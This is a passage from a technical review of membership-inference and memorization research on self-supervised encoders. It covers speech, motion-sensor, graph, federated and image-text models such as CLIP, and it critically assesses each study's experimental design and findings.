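The members came from LibriSpeech, a collection of read English. When the non-members came from other parts of LibriSpeech, the improved attack's AUC for utterances was 0.94 on HuBERT, 0.92 on both wav2vec 2.0 and TERA, and 0.83 on CPC. For speakers, it exceeded 0.999 on all four models. When the non-members came from VCTK, a separate collection, the utterance AUC rose to 0.94 on CPC and fell to 0.88 on TERA, while the speaker AUCs stayed above 0.997. The contrastive models did not leak consistently more or less than the others.

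The speaker results are suspiciously good. The network was trained on only one speaker labelled "seen" and one labelled "unseen", and neither was in the encoder's training set. All the members came from a part of LibriSpeech with clear recordings, while two of the four parts that supplied non-members contain speech that is harder to transcribe. The network may therefore have been responding to recording quality as well as any trace of training.

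Tseng and colleagues also played the recordings backwards before sending them to the encoders, and the speaker attack still had an AUC above 0.999. They conclude that reversing the training audio would not protect speakers. But reversal largely preserves the background noise and the microphone's characteristics, as well as much of the sound of a voice, so the attack could have relied on any of these.

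According to the study's text, smaller training sets reduced leakage about speakers, but its results suggest that more data reduces leakage, as Liu and Qu found for images. The basic attack's AUC for TERA was 0.77 after training on 100 hours of speech and 0.60 after 960 hours. For wav2vec 2.0, it was 0.94 after 960 hours and 0.93 after 60,000. Larger networks also leaked less in this study, contrary to most of the image results. For speakers, the AUC fell from 0.93 for the base version of wav2vec 2.0 to 0.87 for the large one.

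### Motion sensors

Accelerometers and gyroscopes in phones and watches record how a person moves. In *Membership Inference Against Self-supervised IMU Sensing Applications*, Zhao, Wang and Wang (2025) attacked a contrastive SimCLR encoder and LIMU-BERT, which learns by predicting masked parts of the signal. They trained both on three public datasets and kept some users out of training as non-members. The attack still tests each reading separately, and each is only 120 time steps long.

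The attacker sorts readings into moving and still, then makes 100 altered copies of each. If the person is moving, the attacker flattens 20 of the reading's 120 time steps. If the person is still, the attacker multiplies the accelerometer values by a random factor between 10 and 40. Zhao and colleagues expect an overfitted encoder to recognize some altered copies of a training reading and miss others, so they flag readings whose copies produce unusually uneven results.

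EncoderMI looks for the opposite sign of membership, which is unusually close agreement between altered copies of an input. Both signs can be valid because EncoderMI uses the alterations that training taught the encoder to ignore, while this attack uses different ones.

The table shows the share of member readings each attack identifies at a 1% false-positive rate, where guessing would identify 1%. "New attack" is the version for an attacker who has other data similar to the training data, and EncoderMI is the version that uses a simple threshold.

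| Collection | SimCLR, new attack | SimCLR, EncoderMI | LIMU-BERT, new attack | LIMU-BERT, EncoderMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHAR | 9.2% | 1.8% | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| MotionSense | 9.9% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| UCI | 2.3% | 2.5% | 2.3% | 1.3% |

These rates are low, but a person produces many readings. Suppose an attacker has 100 readings from each person and flags anyone with at least five positive results. If the readings were independent, the attacker would find about 96% of members and wrongly flag about 0.3% of non-members at the HHAR rates for SimCLR. Real readings from one person resemble one another, so the gain would be smaller. Zhao and colleagues did not test an attack that combines readings.

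They did test attacks on a classifier built on the encoder and trained on the members' labelled readings. On HHAR with SimCLR, an attack using only the classifier's loss found 20.9% of members, more than twice the 9.2% found from the encoder's embeddings. The classifier can therefore add to the leakage, which was one of the doubts about He and Zhang's comparison. Fine-tuning the encoder on new users' data did not reliably remove the leak about the original users, and sometimes made it worse.

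### Links in a graph

A graph consists of nodes, such as people, and links between them, such as friendships. Graph contrastive learning makes views of a graph by deleting or adding links, then trains an encoder to give each node similar embeddings in different views. In *GCL-Leak*, Wang and Wang (2024) tried to infer whether two nodes were linked in the training graph. They tested four contrastive models, GRACE, MVGRL, GCA and CCA-SSG. Their earlier paper, *Link Membership Inference Attacks against Unsupervised Graph Representation Learning*, studied the same risk for graph embeddings in general.

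The attacker is a server that coordinates training for several organizations. It knows the model and receives every node's embedding in every view, which is far more than an ordinary customer would see. Linked nodes tend to have similar embeddings, but the random link changes used to create the views weaken this pattern. The server therefore trains a classifier on another graph whose links it knows, using for each pair of nodes only the views that left their link status unchanged. It then applies the classifier to the target graph.

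On two citation networks and a Facebook friendship network, accuracy ranged from 83% to 100% when the attacker learned from part of the target graph. Accuracy fell to between 57% and 80% when the attacker learned from a different graph. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack on GRACE found 33% to 55% of links, and the attack on MVGRL found 7% to 8%.

The Facebook network has 4,039 users and 88,234 friendships, and the attacker trained on 70% of those friendships. If the attacker then checked every remaining pair of users, the attack on GRACE would find about 14,400 of the 26,470 unknown friendships and wrongly flag about 8,000 pairs, so about 64% of the flagged pairs would be real friends.

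This is a serious leak of relationships, but it may not involve memorization. Wang and Wang's published counts of test pairs show that the members were practically all the links in each graph, so the non-members must have been pairs with no link. The attack therefore distinguishes friends from strangers, but not friendships used in training from real friendships left out. An encoder may give two friends similar embeddings just because they have similar profiles or many friends in common.

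Consistent with this, attacks were generally more accurate on graphs where similar nodes tend to be linked. To test for memorization, researchers could remove some real links before training and check whether the attack still found them. They could also measure how well an attacker could guess links from the profiles alone. Jayaraman and Evans raised this imputation question about tables, and none of the four comparison attacks in *GCL-Leak* resolves it.

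### Federated contrastive learning

In federated learning, each participant, or client, keeps its data on its own machines. A server sends out the current encoder, the clients train it on their own data, and the server averages the changes they send back. In the graph setting above, clients send embeddings instead. In their survey *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Bai, Hu and colleagues count membership inference among the key threats to federated learning, even when clients share only model updates. People nonetheless often describe federated learning as private by design because raw data never leave the client.

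Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Information Leakage in Federated Contrastive Learning*, tested membership attacks on federated MoCo using three collections of small images. The attacker is one of the clients, so it receives the shared encoder and can query it without limit. The simplest attack is a version of EncoderMI that uses only the three highest similarities between an image's altered copies. It was right 91.4% of the time on CIFAR-10, 93.2% on CIFAR-100 and 90.5% on SVHN, a collection of house-number images.

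These accuracies are for heavily overfitted encoders. The researchers sped up overfitting by starting from an encoder already trained for 500 rounds. After the first 100 rounds of federated training, most attacks were right only about 60% of the time, though an attack that combined similarity, loss and prediction confidence did better. The study reports no results at low false-positive rates, but the precision and recall for CIFAR-10 imply that the similarity attack wrongly flagged about 11% of non-members as members.

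A client can also attack actively, by changing the encoder's weights to increase the loss on the images it is testing. On a finished encoder, the loss rose more slowly for members, and the attack was right more than 80% of the time with the best threshold. A client could do the same during training and send the altered encoder to the server. If another client holds the image, that client's training should bring the loss back down. Chen, Wang and colleagues show loss curves for this version but don't report its accuracy.

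A positive result means that some client trained on the image, but it does not identify which one. If the group has only two hospitals, the attacking hospital would know that it was the other.

These tests concern single images, but federated training may also encourage an encoder to recognize people. *A Mutual Information Perspective on Federated Contrastive Learning* (Louizos, Reisser and Korzhenkov, 2024) shows that adding a user-verification loss to each client's SimCLR loss brings training closer to the goal of learning from all the data together. If each client is one person's phone, verifying the client means verifying the person. This is a possible reason for person-level leakage, but the result does not measure such leakage.

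### How the designs compare

| Study | Verdict on | Non-members | Input for one verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG study | A patient | Patients in other collections | Up to 2,000 windows |
| Tseng and colleagues | An utterance | Other parts of LibriSpeech, or VCTK | One recording |
| Tseng and colleagues | A speaker | The same sources | Several recordings |
| Zhao and colleagues | A sensor reading | Users kept out of training | One reading and 100 altered copies |
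| Wang and Wang | A link | Pairs with no link | Both nodes' embeddings in many views |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | An image | Test images from the same collection | Several altered copies |

The two person-level tests apparently used members' training recordings as queries, so they don't show whether an attacker could detect a participant from a new recording, which may be all the attacker has. Detecting participants from new recordings would resemble linkage, which Bajar and colleagues tested on brain scans.

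A better test would compare three groups: training records, new records from the same people, and records from other people. A difference between the first two groups would indicate that the encoder memorized records, while a difference between the last two would indicate that its embeddings distinguish people in the training data from everyone else.

Zhao and colleagues report losses for roughly these groups, using a classifier built on the SimCLR encoder. On HHAR the loss was 0.044 for training readings, 0.052 for new readings like them (presumably from the same users) and 0.713 for the users kept out of training. Nearly all the difference was between the users in training and those kept out. However, only two users were kept out, and they may simply have moved differently from the other seven.

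The evidence that contrastive encoders leak more than masked ones trained on the same data is moderate for embeddings and weak for other outputs. The closest comparison is between SimCLR and MAE-CNN in the ECG study, since both use convolutional networks. SimCLR's embeddings leaked more on all five collections, but the attack compares distances between embeddings, and contrastive training directly shapes those distances. A different attack might extract more from the masked encoder. In the motion study, SimCLR leaked more than LIMU-BERT on two collections and equally on the third under the stronger of the two new attacks, but the two models also used different networks.

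## Measuring memorization by training with and without given records

Researchers can avoid the effect of differences between members and non-members by training two models in the same way, including a record in only one model's training set, and comparing what the two models reveal about that record. The model trained without the record is called the reference model.

A reference model is necessary because an encoder can often guess things about a picture it wasn't trained on. An animal photographed against water is more likely to be a water bird than a camel, and any encoder trained on enough wildlife photographs can learn that correlation. Suppose an encoder trained on a particular photograph links its patch of water to a black swan, while the reference model, trained without that photograph, links it only to water animals in general. Unless the difference is due to chance, the extra detail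 must come from the photograph, and only that detail counts as memorization.

### The déjà vu test

Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, built a test on this idea:

1. They trained two encoders with the same method and settings on two sets of ImageNet pictures. Every picture used for testing belonged to only one of the sets. They kept another 500,000 labelled pictures as a public set.
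2. From each test picture they took the largest crop that did not overlap the box annotators had drawn around the main object, so the crop showed only background.
3. They embedded the crop with the encoder that had trained on the picture, found the 100 public pictures with the closest embeddings, and took the most common label among them as a guess at the hidden object.
4. They repeated the third step with the other encoder and compared how often the two were right.

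Random guesses among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. The encoder trained on the picture can do better because training pulls the embeddings of a picture's crops together. A crop of water may end up with an embedding similar to that of a crop of the swan beside it, and therefore close to the embeddings of public pictures of swans.

Meehan and colleagues summarize the results in one number, the déjà vu score. They rank each encoder's guesses by how strongly the 100 neighbours agree, then take the first encoder's accuracy on its most confident fifth of the pictures and subtract the reference encoder's accuracy on its own most confident fifth. They chose a fifth because the gap for VICReg, the method they studied most closely, was near its largest there, so VICReg's score is close to the highest it could get from any choice of fraction.

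### Longer training and larger training sets

With VICReg trained on 300,000 pictures, the score rose from under 10 percentage points after 250 passes through the data to over 30 after 1,000. The original VICReg and SimCLR papers both used 1,000 passes, so that much training is ordinary for these methods.

Developers usually check for overfitting by training a simple classifier on the embeddings and comparing its accuracy on training pictures with its accuracy on new ones. After 250 passes, the difference had changed by only a few points while the déjà vu score had tripled, so this check would have missed the increase. An encoder can apparently support equally good classification of old and new pictures while linking particular backgrounds to particular objects.

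The score hardly changed when Meehan and colleagues varied the training set from 100,000 to 500,000 pictures, although the classifier's gap fell by more than half. EncoderMI, by contrast, became less accurate as the training set grew. The number of training passes may matter, because Meehan and colleagues kept it at 1,000, so the encoder processed each picture equally often whatever the size of the set. A developer with far more data would usually make fewer passes.

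After 1,000 training passes, for more than 15% of pictures, the encoder trained on the picture guessed the object correctly and the reference encoder did not. The reverse was true for fewer than 5%. Those reverse cases must be due to chance, because the reference encoder had never trained on those pictures. Chance should also account for about as many of the cases where only the trained encoder was correct. Subtracting these leaves at least 10% of pictures that VICReg had memorized.

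This estimate applies only to pictures with an annotated box and a background crop of at least 100 × 100 pixels. It could also be too low, because the test measures only leakage of the object's class. ImageNet has a single class for badgers, but for some training pictures of European badgers, the neighbours of the background crop were all European badgers, and for some pictures of American badgers, they were all American badgers. Meehan and colleagues selected these examples by hand from the most confident guesses, so the examples show that such details can leak, but not how often.

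The study also includes reconstructions, such as a black swan generated from a crop of water. A separate image generator produced these images from the average embedding of the five nearest public pictures, so they show what kind of object was in the original photograph, and sometimes its position, but are not copies of the photograph.

### Scores by training method

The table shows the déjà vu scores for six training methods, along with the accuracy of a simple classifier using the encoder's embeddings.

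| Method | Contrasts with negatives? | Déjà vu score | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | No | 33.2 | 55.2% |
| Barlow Twins | No | 30.5 | 54.4% |
| DINO | No | 14.5 | 55.7% |
| SimCLR | Yes | 10.0 | 54.1% |
| Supervised | No | 8.9 | 61.1% |
| BYOL | No | 8.0 | 59.4% |

SimCLR is the only strictly contrastive method tested, and its memorization score is less than a third of VICReg's. The estimate that 10% of pictures are memorized comes from VICReg, so it is wrong to cite it as a finding about contrastive learning. Classifiers built on SimCLR and Barlow Twins embeddings are almost equally accurate, so the usefulness of the embeddings doesn't explain the differences in memorization.

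Meehan and colleagues' comparison of SimCLR with the supervised model avoids several problems with He and Zhang's. They trained both models with the same picture alterations, the same main network and 1,000 passes, with no extra pretraining. SimCLR showed slightly more memorization than the supervised model, even though supervised training directly teaches a network to assign a background crop its picture's label. This suggests that contrastive training offers no general protection against memorization. The finding is consistent with He and Zhang's result, which concerned membership attacks on class predictions.

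These scores come from the output of the projection head, which developers usually discard. When Meehan and colleagues repeated the test on the encoder's embedding, VICReg's memorization almost disappeared, while SimCLR's was about as strong as before. SimCLR therefore memorized markedly more than VICReg in the vectors that people store and share. Meehan and colleagues suggest this is because VICReg's head has three layers and SimCLR's has two, so removing VICReg's head takes the embedding further from the loss.

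The ranking also depends on settings. SimCLR's memorization peaked within a narrow range of temperatures, and VICReg's varied similarly with the weight its loss gives to matching views. The table includes only one configuration per method, so it can't establish that any method is inherently safer than another.

### What an outsider would need

The two encoders differ systematically only in which pictures they trained on, so the average gap between them is the causal effect of including a picture in training. This makes the déjà vu test better evidence of memorization than most membership attacks. It is weaker evidence that an outsider could learn anything useful.

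To repeat the attack, an outsider would need the background of a training picture but not the object in front of it. Meehan and colleagues acknowledge that the exact pixels of such a crop are harder to find than text to prompt a language model with. Someone might have a cropped version of a published photograph, but people who have part of a picture often have the rest. The outsider would also need a large labelled collection similar to the training data and, for methods such as VICReg, access to the projection head.

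An outsider can make the guess without a reference encoder, but can't then tell whether it came from memorization or correlation. On the 1% of pictures where VICReg's guesses were most confident, almost 95% were right. Some of those pictures have revealing backgrounds, such as a basketball player beside a hidden ball. An outsider who only wants the answer may not care about the difference, but, as Jayaraman and Evans found with hospital records, leaving a record out of training prevents only the leaks due to memorization.

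The test also gives little direct evidence about people. Meehan and colleagues blurred the faces in ImageNet and measured whether a background revealed a type of object. They suggest that an encoder could link a person's face to the place or activity in a photograph, but they did not test this.

### SSLMem

The déjà vu test needs labels and pictures with a separable background. Wang, Kaleem and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization*, proposed a measure called SSLMem that needs neither. It uses the same sign of training as EncoderMI, the agreement between views of an item, but subtracts the result for a reference model:

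SSLMem(x) = E[d(g(x′), g(x″))] − E[d(f(x′), f(x″))]

Here x′ and x″ are random views of item x, d is the distance between their embeddings, f is an encoder trained on a set that includes x, and g is an encoder trained without x. The averages run over views and over repeated training runs. If the embeddings of two views of a photograph are 0.9 apart on average under g and 0.5 apart under f, the score is 0.4 before rescaling. A plain photograph whose views have embeddings 0.5 apart under both encoders scores 0, although EncoderMI might flag it as a member because those embeddings are so close.

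Training a new encoder for every item would take far too much computation, so Wang, Kaleem and colleagues left out many items at once. On CIFAR10, they trained two encoders, f and g, on the same 40,000 pictures, plus 5,000 candidate pictures for f and 5,000 different pictures for g. They rescaled the memorization scores to run from −1 to 1, so a score of 0.3 doesn't mean that the encoder memorized 30% of the pictures or 30% of each picture.

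| Method and network | CIFAR10 | STL10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, ResNet-50 | 0.339 | 0.321 | 0.301 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 0.327 | 0.319 | 0.311 |
| DINO, vision transformer | 0.334 | 0.321 | 0.309 |
| Masked autoencoder, vision transformer | 0.307 | 0.284 | 0.271 |

SSLMem measures memorization in the encoder's own embedding, and it gives SimCLR, DINO and VICReg similar scores. VICReg scored 0.334 on CIFAR10 and 0.311 on ImageNet. SSLMem, which is based on view agreement, therefore doesn't show the large differences between methods seen in the déjà vu table. Masked autoencoders scored lowest, as they did in the ECG study's embedding attack, though again both tests measure distances between embeddings.

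Wang, Kaleem and colleagues also ran a version of the déjà vu test on three of these methods, and the masked autoencoder scored highest. On CIFAR10, the test classed 27.4% of pictures as memorized for the masked autoencoder, 25.5% for DINO and 25.2% for VICReg. They suggest that filling in hidden patches trains an encoder to connect backgrounds with objects, which the déjà vu test detects and SSLMem largely does not. Neither measure captures everything an encoder has memorized, so a low score on one is poor evidence of safety.

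Pictures that neither encoder had trained on should have an average score of zero, but with a masked autoencoder on CIFAR10 they averaged 0.100, about a third of the candidates' 0.307. Pictures that both encoders had trained on averaged −0.001, as expected. Wang, Kaleem and colleagues attribute the difference between these two control groups to only one having been in the training sets, but that doesn't explain why f should match views of unfamiliar pictures better than g. Inclusion clearly raises the scores, since g's own pictures averaged −0.312, but the small error margins understate the uncertainty about the exact size of the effect.

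### Does memorization improve the features?

The most memorized pictures tended to be atypical, such as oddly written digits. Wang, Kaleem and colleagues argue that memorizing them makes an encoder more useful, and they state this as a general finding in their title. Their argument extends one Feldman (2020) made about supervised learning. If a collection contains only one photograph of a rare kind of bird, a model has no general pattern to learn the bird from, so retaining the photograph gives it a better chance of recognizing another bird of that kind.

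In their main experiment, they trained a masked autoencoder on 25,000 CIFAR10 pictures, removed between 500 and 16,000 of the most memorized ones, and trained it again. Accuracy on three later classification tasks fell further than when they removed the same number of random pictures. They found the same pattern on ImageNet, where the later task was to outline objects. The table gives the overlap between predicted and true outlines, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the accuracy of a classifier.

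| Pictures removed | Outline overlap | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 69.9% |
| 10,000 at random | 45.1 | 68.9% |
| 10,000 most memorized | 44.8 | 68.3% |
| 20,000 at random | 44.4 | 67.6% |
| 20,000 most memorized | 43.8 | 66.5% |

Removing the memorized pictures lowers overlap by only 0.3 to 0.6 points more than removing random ones, and accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.1 points more, while accuracy varies by about 0.8 to 1.0 points between runs. The experiment also removes the pictures along with the memorization, so it shows only that atypical pictures are somewhat more valuable than random ones. That could be true even if the encoder learned only general features from them.

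In a second experiment, Wang, Kaleem and colleagues kept the same pictures but added a term to the training loss that penalized close agreement between views. Both memorization and accuracy fell as they increased the term's weight. But agreement between views also makes the features useful in general, as Wang and Isola's analysis suggests. The penalty reduces agreement for every picture, memorized or not, so the drop in accuracy can't be attributed to reduced memorization alone. The experiments reported in the main paper also all used masked autoencoders, so they provide even weaker evidence about contrastive encoders.

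Even if memorization improves accuracy for everyone who uses a medical encoder, the privacy risk falls on the patients whose scans it memorized. Those patients are likely to be the ones with rare conditions, who are also the easiest to recognize. The possible benefit is a reason to expect that removing memorization will reduce accuracy somewhat, but it doesn't make the leak less serious.

### Recovering objects from a caption

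Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, adapted the déjà vu test to image-text models such as CLIP by replacing the background crop with the caption. They embedded a training picture's caption, retrieved the public pictures with the closest embeddings, and used an object detector to identify the objects in them. They checked how many of those objects also appeared in the training picture, and repeated the search with a reference model trained on other pairs.

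One example picture has a caption about workers making dishes in a commercial kitchen. The detector finds 16 kinds of object in the picture, including a ketchup bottle, a soda can and a belt, which the caption doesn't mention. If the pictures retrieved with the target model contained 12 of the 16 and those retrieved with the reference model contained 8, recall would be 75% and 50%, a gap of 25 percentage points.

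To measure memorization across a whole training set, Jayaraman and colleagues take the share of pairs on which the target model does better and subtract the share on which the reference model does better. For a CLIP model trained on 10 million pairs from the web, this difference was 9.1% for precision and 9.2% for recall. It would be close to zero if the model had memorized nothing. Because it is a net difference, it doesn't mean the model memorized exactly 9% of the pairs.

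Memorization fell steadily as the training set grew from 1 million to 50 million pairs, unlike in the VICReg experiments. Training ran for 200 passes through the data, which encourages memorization, but some memorization remained even when training stopped after 20 passes.

The gap also varies widely between pairs, which the average doesn't show. When Jayaraman and colleagues ranked training pairs by how close the caption's embedding was to that of a public picture, the gaps for the top pair and the top ten could exceed 0.3. An outsider could calculate this ranking without seeing the training pictures. A second ranking, by how many objects the target model correctly recovered, gave larger gaps, but it overstates memorization, because picking the cases where one model did best would make it look better even if both models were equally good and only made different errors. Repeating the ranking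 with the two models' roles reversed would show how much of the gap comes from this selection.

This version of the test is closer to a realistic attack than the one with background crops, because an attacker may well know a photograph's caption or headline without having the photograph. However, the attack reveals only a list of objects likely to be in the photograph. The researchers blurred the faces in the web data, as with ImageNet, so the results don't show whether a caption could reveal who was in a picture.

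### Wrong captions and mismatched recordings

Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, measured memorization of image-text pairs without an object detector or a public dataset. Their measure, CLIPMem, starts with an alignment score for a picture I and its caption T:

alignment = sim(I, T) − average sim(I, unrelated captions) − average sim(unrelated pictures, T)

CLIPMem is a picture-caption pair's alignment under a model trained with the pair minus its alignment under a model trained without it. Alignment subtracts similarity to unrelated captions and pictures, so a model can't score highly just by giving every picture and caption similar embeddings.

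The researchers trained the models on COCO, a set of captioned everyday photographs. To test whether incorrect captions cause memorization, they shuffled the captions of 500 of the 5,000 candidate pictures. The average CLIPMem score was 0.586 for the shuffled pairs and 0.440 for the correctly captioned ones. A model can't predict a caption about a train from a photograph of a dog, so it can match the two only by memorizing the pair.

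Removing some memorized data can make an image-text model more accurate, which complicates the claim that memorization helps. When Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues removed up to about 100 of the most memorized COCO pairs and retrained the model, its accuracy on ImageNet rose sharply. Accuracy fell as they removed more, and somewhere between 400 and 800 removals it dropped below the level reached by removing random pairs. They explain that the first pairs removed are badly captioned ones, which harm the features, while later removals take out atypical pairs, which help.

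Their claim that the text encoder memorizes more than the image encoder is less well supported. It rests on SSLMem scores of 0.209 for text and 0.168 for images, but the text views were five captions written by different people, while the image views were crops. If the captions and crops vary by different amounts, the scores could differ for that reason. The paper also gives 0.209 as the image encoder's score in a later comparison with DINO, so at least one of the figures seems to be mislabelled.

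In that comparison, only 47 of the 500 pictures that CLIP's image encoder memorized most were also among DINO's top 500. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues conclude that the two methods memorize different pictures. Two random lists of 500 from the 5,000 candidates would share about 50 pictures, so the result fits their conclusion, but it would also fit a score too noisy to rank individual pictures reliably. Comparing two separately trained pairs of CLIP models would distinguish these explanations.

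*MultiMem* (Wang, Boenisch and colleagues, 2026) extended the measure to models that match three or four kinds of data, such as audio, video and text. It adds up the similarities between all parts of an item, subtracts their similarities to unrelated items, and compares the result between models trained with and without the item. In a model for video and text, the most memorized items were mostly videos with wrong captions. In a model that also used audio, they were items whose parts had little to do with one another. These findings come from inspecting the highest-scoring items, so they are weaker evidence that mismatches cause memorization than the experiment with shuffled captions.

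MultiMem also found no sign that more memorization means better features. In a model of audio, pictures and text, one change to training lowered the memorization score from 0.332 to 0.264 and raised the share of successful searches from 36.9% to 43.1%. Wang, Boenisch and colleagues conclude that memorization has to be measured across all kinds of data together, partly because the three-way score is higher than the score for any pair. But in all eight training runs they report for this model, the three-way score equals half the sum of the three pair scores, to within 0.001. That is one and a half times their average, so the higher three-way score isn't evidence of memorization that the pair scores missed.

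The pattern in both studies suggests that pairs of names and faces could be especially vulnerable to memorization. Models may memorize pairs most strongly when no general rule connects the parts, and nothing in a face predicts the person's name. None of these experiments tested this directly.

### Testing released models without a second model

All of these measures require a second training run, which is impractical for large released models. *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently* (Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2025) replaces the reference encoder with a method that needs less compute to estimate how well a background predicts an object. One version uses an ordinary image classifier trained on 300,000 background crops, none from the images being tested.

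The other version uses software to list the things visible in the background. To estimate the probability of each object class, it starts with how common the class is, then multiplies by how many times as often each listed thing appears behind that class as in backgrounds generally. If 1 picture in 1,000 shows a black swan, and water and reeds are each ten times as common behind black swans as in backgrounds generally, the estimate is 0.001 × 10 × 10 = 10%. This calculation treats the listed things as independent, which overstates the evidence when they usually appear together.

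For encoders trained on 300,000 pictures, the image classifier gave average scores similar to those from a second encoder. VICReg and Barlow Twins again scored much higher than DINO. Agreement on individual pictures was poor. Different reference models agreed on only about 40% of the pictures whose objects can be inferred from the background, and second encoders trained on the same data disagreed about as much. A model's average score is therefore fairly robust to the choice of reference, but that choice can change whether the test classes a particular person's photograph as memorized.

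Kokhlikyan and colleagues then tested released versions of VICReg, Barlow Twins and DINO, which were trained on all of ImageNet. All three memorized less than the versions trained on 300,000 pictures. Kokhlikyan and colleagues attribute this to the larger training set, but Meehan and colleagues had found that size made almost no difference up to 500,000 pictures. Size may matter only beyond that point, or other differences in training may explain the result. None of the three methods uses negatives, so these results are not direct evidence about released contrastive encoders such as SimCLR or MoCo.

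The researchers also tested a CLIP model, which is a contrastive image-text model, trained on a public collection of 15 million pairs. As a reference, they used a text model to find public captions similar to each training caption, then listed the objects in the accompanying pictures. Based on the ten most likely objects, the CLIP model beat this reference for a net 7% of pairs on both precision and recall. For a model they trained themselves on 40 million pairs, the text-model reference gave 7% for precision and 6% for recall, while a full second model gave 6% for both, so using the text model as a shortcut seems to overstate memorization slightly.

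The shortcut supports weaker causal conclusions than the original design because it compares the released encoder with a different kind of system, a background classifier or text model, instead of a second encoder that differs only in its training records. If the released encoder is better at exploiting ordinary correlations, the test counts that advantage as memorization. Running the same comparison on pictures held out of training would measure this error, since the encoder can't have memorized them. The test also requires known training records, so outsiders can't apply it to OpenAI's original CLIP models, whose training data the company has not disclosed.

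## Membership audits of released image-text models

OpenAI has published the weights of its CLIP models but not the 400 million image-text pairs they were trained on. Auditors can run the models on any picture, but they have no confirmed members of the training set on which to test an attack. CLIPMem can't be used here because it needs known training pairs and a second model trained without them. Auditors have therefore guessed which pictures were members, used versions of CLIP with public training data, or trained small models of their own.

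### EncoderMI on OpenAI's CLIP

Liu, Jia and colleagues, who designed EncoderMI, guessed which images CLIP had trained on. OpenAI had collected CLIP's image-text pairs using 500,000 popular keywords, so the researchers searched Google Images for 100 common words, such as "clock", "house" and "bus", and treated the first 1,000 pictures they collected as likely members. For non-members, they downloaded another 2,000 pictures, paired them at random, resized them and joined each pair side by side. CLIP is very unlikely to have trained on these 1,000 composites, since the researchers had just made them. They built a similar test set from Flickr.

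Liu and colleagues then tested CLIP with the EncoderMI classifiers they had trained on their own small encoders. Accuracy was 66.3% to 74.7% on the Google pictures and 71.6% to 74.9% on the Flickr pictures. They concluded that CLIP overfits its training data.

The attack may simply have detected joined pictures. EncoderMI flags a picture as training data when random crops of it have similar embeddings. One crop of a joined picture may show mostly a clock, and another mostly a bus. If every crop fell entirely in one half, about half of the 45 comparisons between crops would be between two unrelated pictures. If the similarity were 0.9 within a picture and 0.6 between pictures, the average would fall from 0.9 to 0.75, even in an encoder trained on neither picture.

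On Google, the attack flagged 87% to 91% of likely members. Either nearly all the likely members were in CLIP's training data, or the attack also flags many pictures that CLIP was not trained on. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their likely members may not have been in the training data.

Running the same test on an encoder whose training set is known to exclude all these pictures would largely settle whether the attack detects membership. If the attack still separated single pictures from joined ones, membership could not explain the separation. In a better test of CLIP itself, the non-members would be single photographs first published after its release in January 2021, although newer photographs may differ from older ones in other ways.

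### Attacks that never query the model

Many audits of large models use test sets whose members and non-members can be told apart without the model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight test sets for models trained on web data. For each they built a "blind" attack, which never queries a model, and it beat the best published attack on all eight.

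LAION-MI is the set closest to CLIP's data. It was built to audit image generators trained on LAION, a public collection of web pictures with captions. Its designers took non-members from a multilingual sister collection, translated the captions into English and selected pairs that were hard to tell from members on average. But the translation program never produced certain characters, such as one kind of space, so any caption containing one had to belong to a member. A blind attack based on short strings of characters found 8.9% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 2.5% for the best attack using the model.

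The blind attack's success doesn't prove that the published attacks use no information from the model. An attack on an image generator may never use the odd characters that gave the blind attack its advantage. But if members and non-members differ before anyone queries the model, a good score can't prove that the model leaked anything. Removing the differences afterwards is unreliable, since LAION-MI was designed to do that and some differences remained.

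Das and colleagues recommend DataComp as a test bed because its members and non-members can come from the same source. The project gathered 12.8 billion image-text pairs, drew smaller pools from them at random and trained CLIP models on the pools. Its medium pool holds 128 million pairs, so the other 99% of the collection can supply non-members. The project trained most of the models on filtered versions of their pools, so an auditor would have to apply the same filter to the non-members.

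### Models with public training data

In *Practical Membership Inference Attacks Against Large-Scale Multi-Modal Models*, Ko, Jin and colleagues (2023) used image-text pairs known to be in the models' training data as members. They attacked three models from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, trained on the 400 million pairs of LAION-400M, and three models trained on CC12M, a collection of 12 million pairs. They took non-members from other public collections after removing overlapping captions and web addresses.

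Their simplest attack flags a picture and its caption as training data if the model gives them similar embeddings. A second version also measures how far the similarity falls when the attacker rotates, crops or recolours the picture. The third, "weakly supervised" attack starts from pairs known not to be in the training data, perhaps because they appeared online after the model was released. From a pool of unknown pairs, it picks those with unusually high similarity and provisionally labels them as training data. It then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their embeddings.

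| Attack | LAION models: AUC | LAION models: members found at 1% false positives | CC12M models: AUC | CC12M models: members found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.75–0.79 | 5–8% | 0.67–0.70 | 2–4% |
| Similarity plus alterations | 0.76–0.80 | 8–9% | 0.71–0.74 | 8–9% |
| Weakly supervised | 0.92–0.94 | 72–76% | 0.79–0.82 | 33–40% |

Ko and colleagues defend their choice of non-members by arguing that a real attacker would also collect them from another source. That describes an attacker's position fairly, but the measurement is still open to the blind-baseline objection. Das and colleagues didn't include this data among their eight datasets, so nobody has shown how well a blind attack would do on it.

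These results may not show that the attack detects membership. LAION's creators had used OpenAI's CLIP to discard pairs whose picture and caption matched poorly, so another CLIP-like model would probably rate the remaining pairs as similar even if it had never trained on them. The filter can't explain the results for CC12M, where some of the non-members came from LAION, which should have made the attack harder. The CC12M models may have given higher similarity to their own training pairs, or just to captions written in the style of CC12M.

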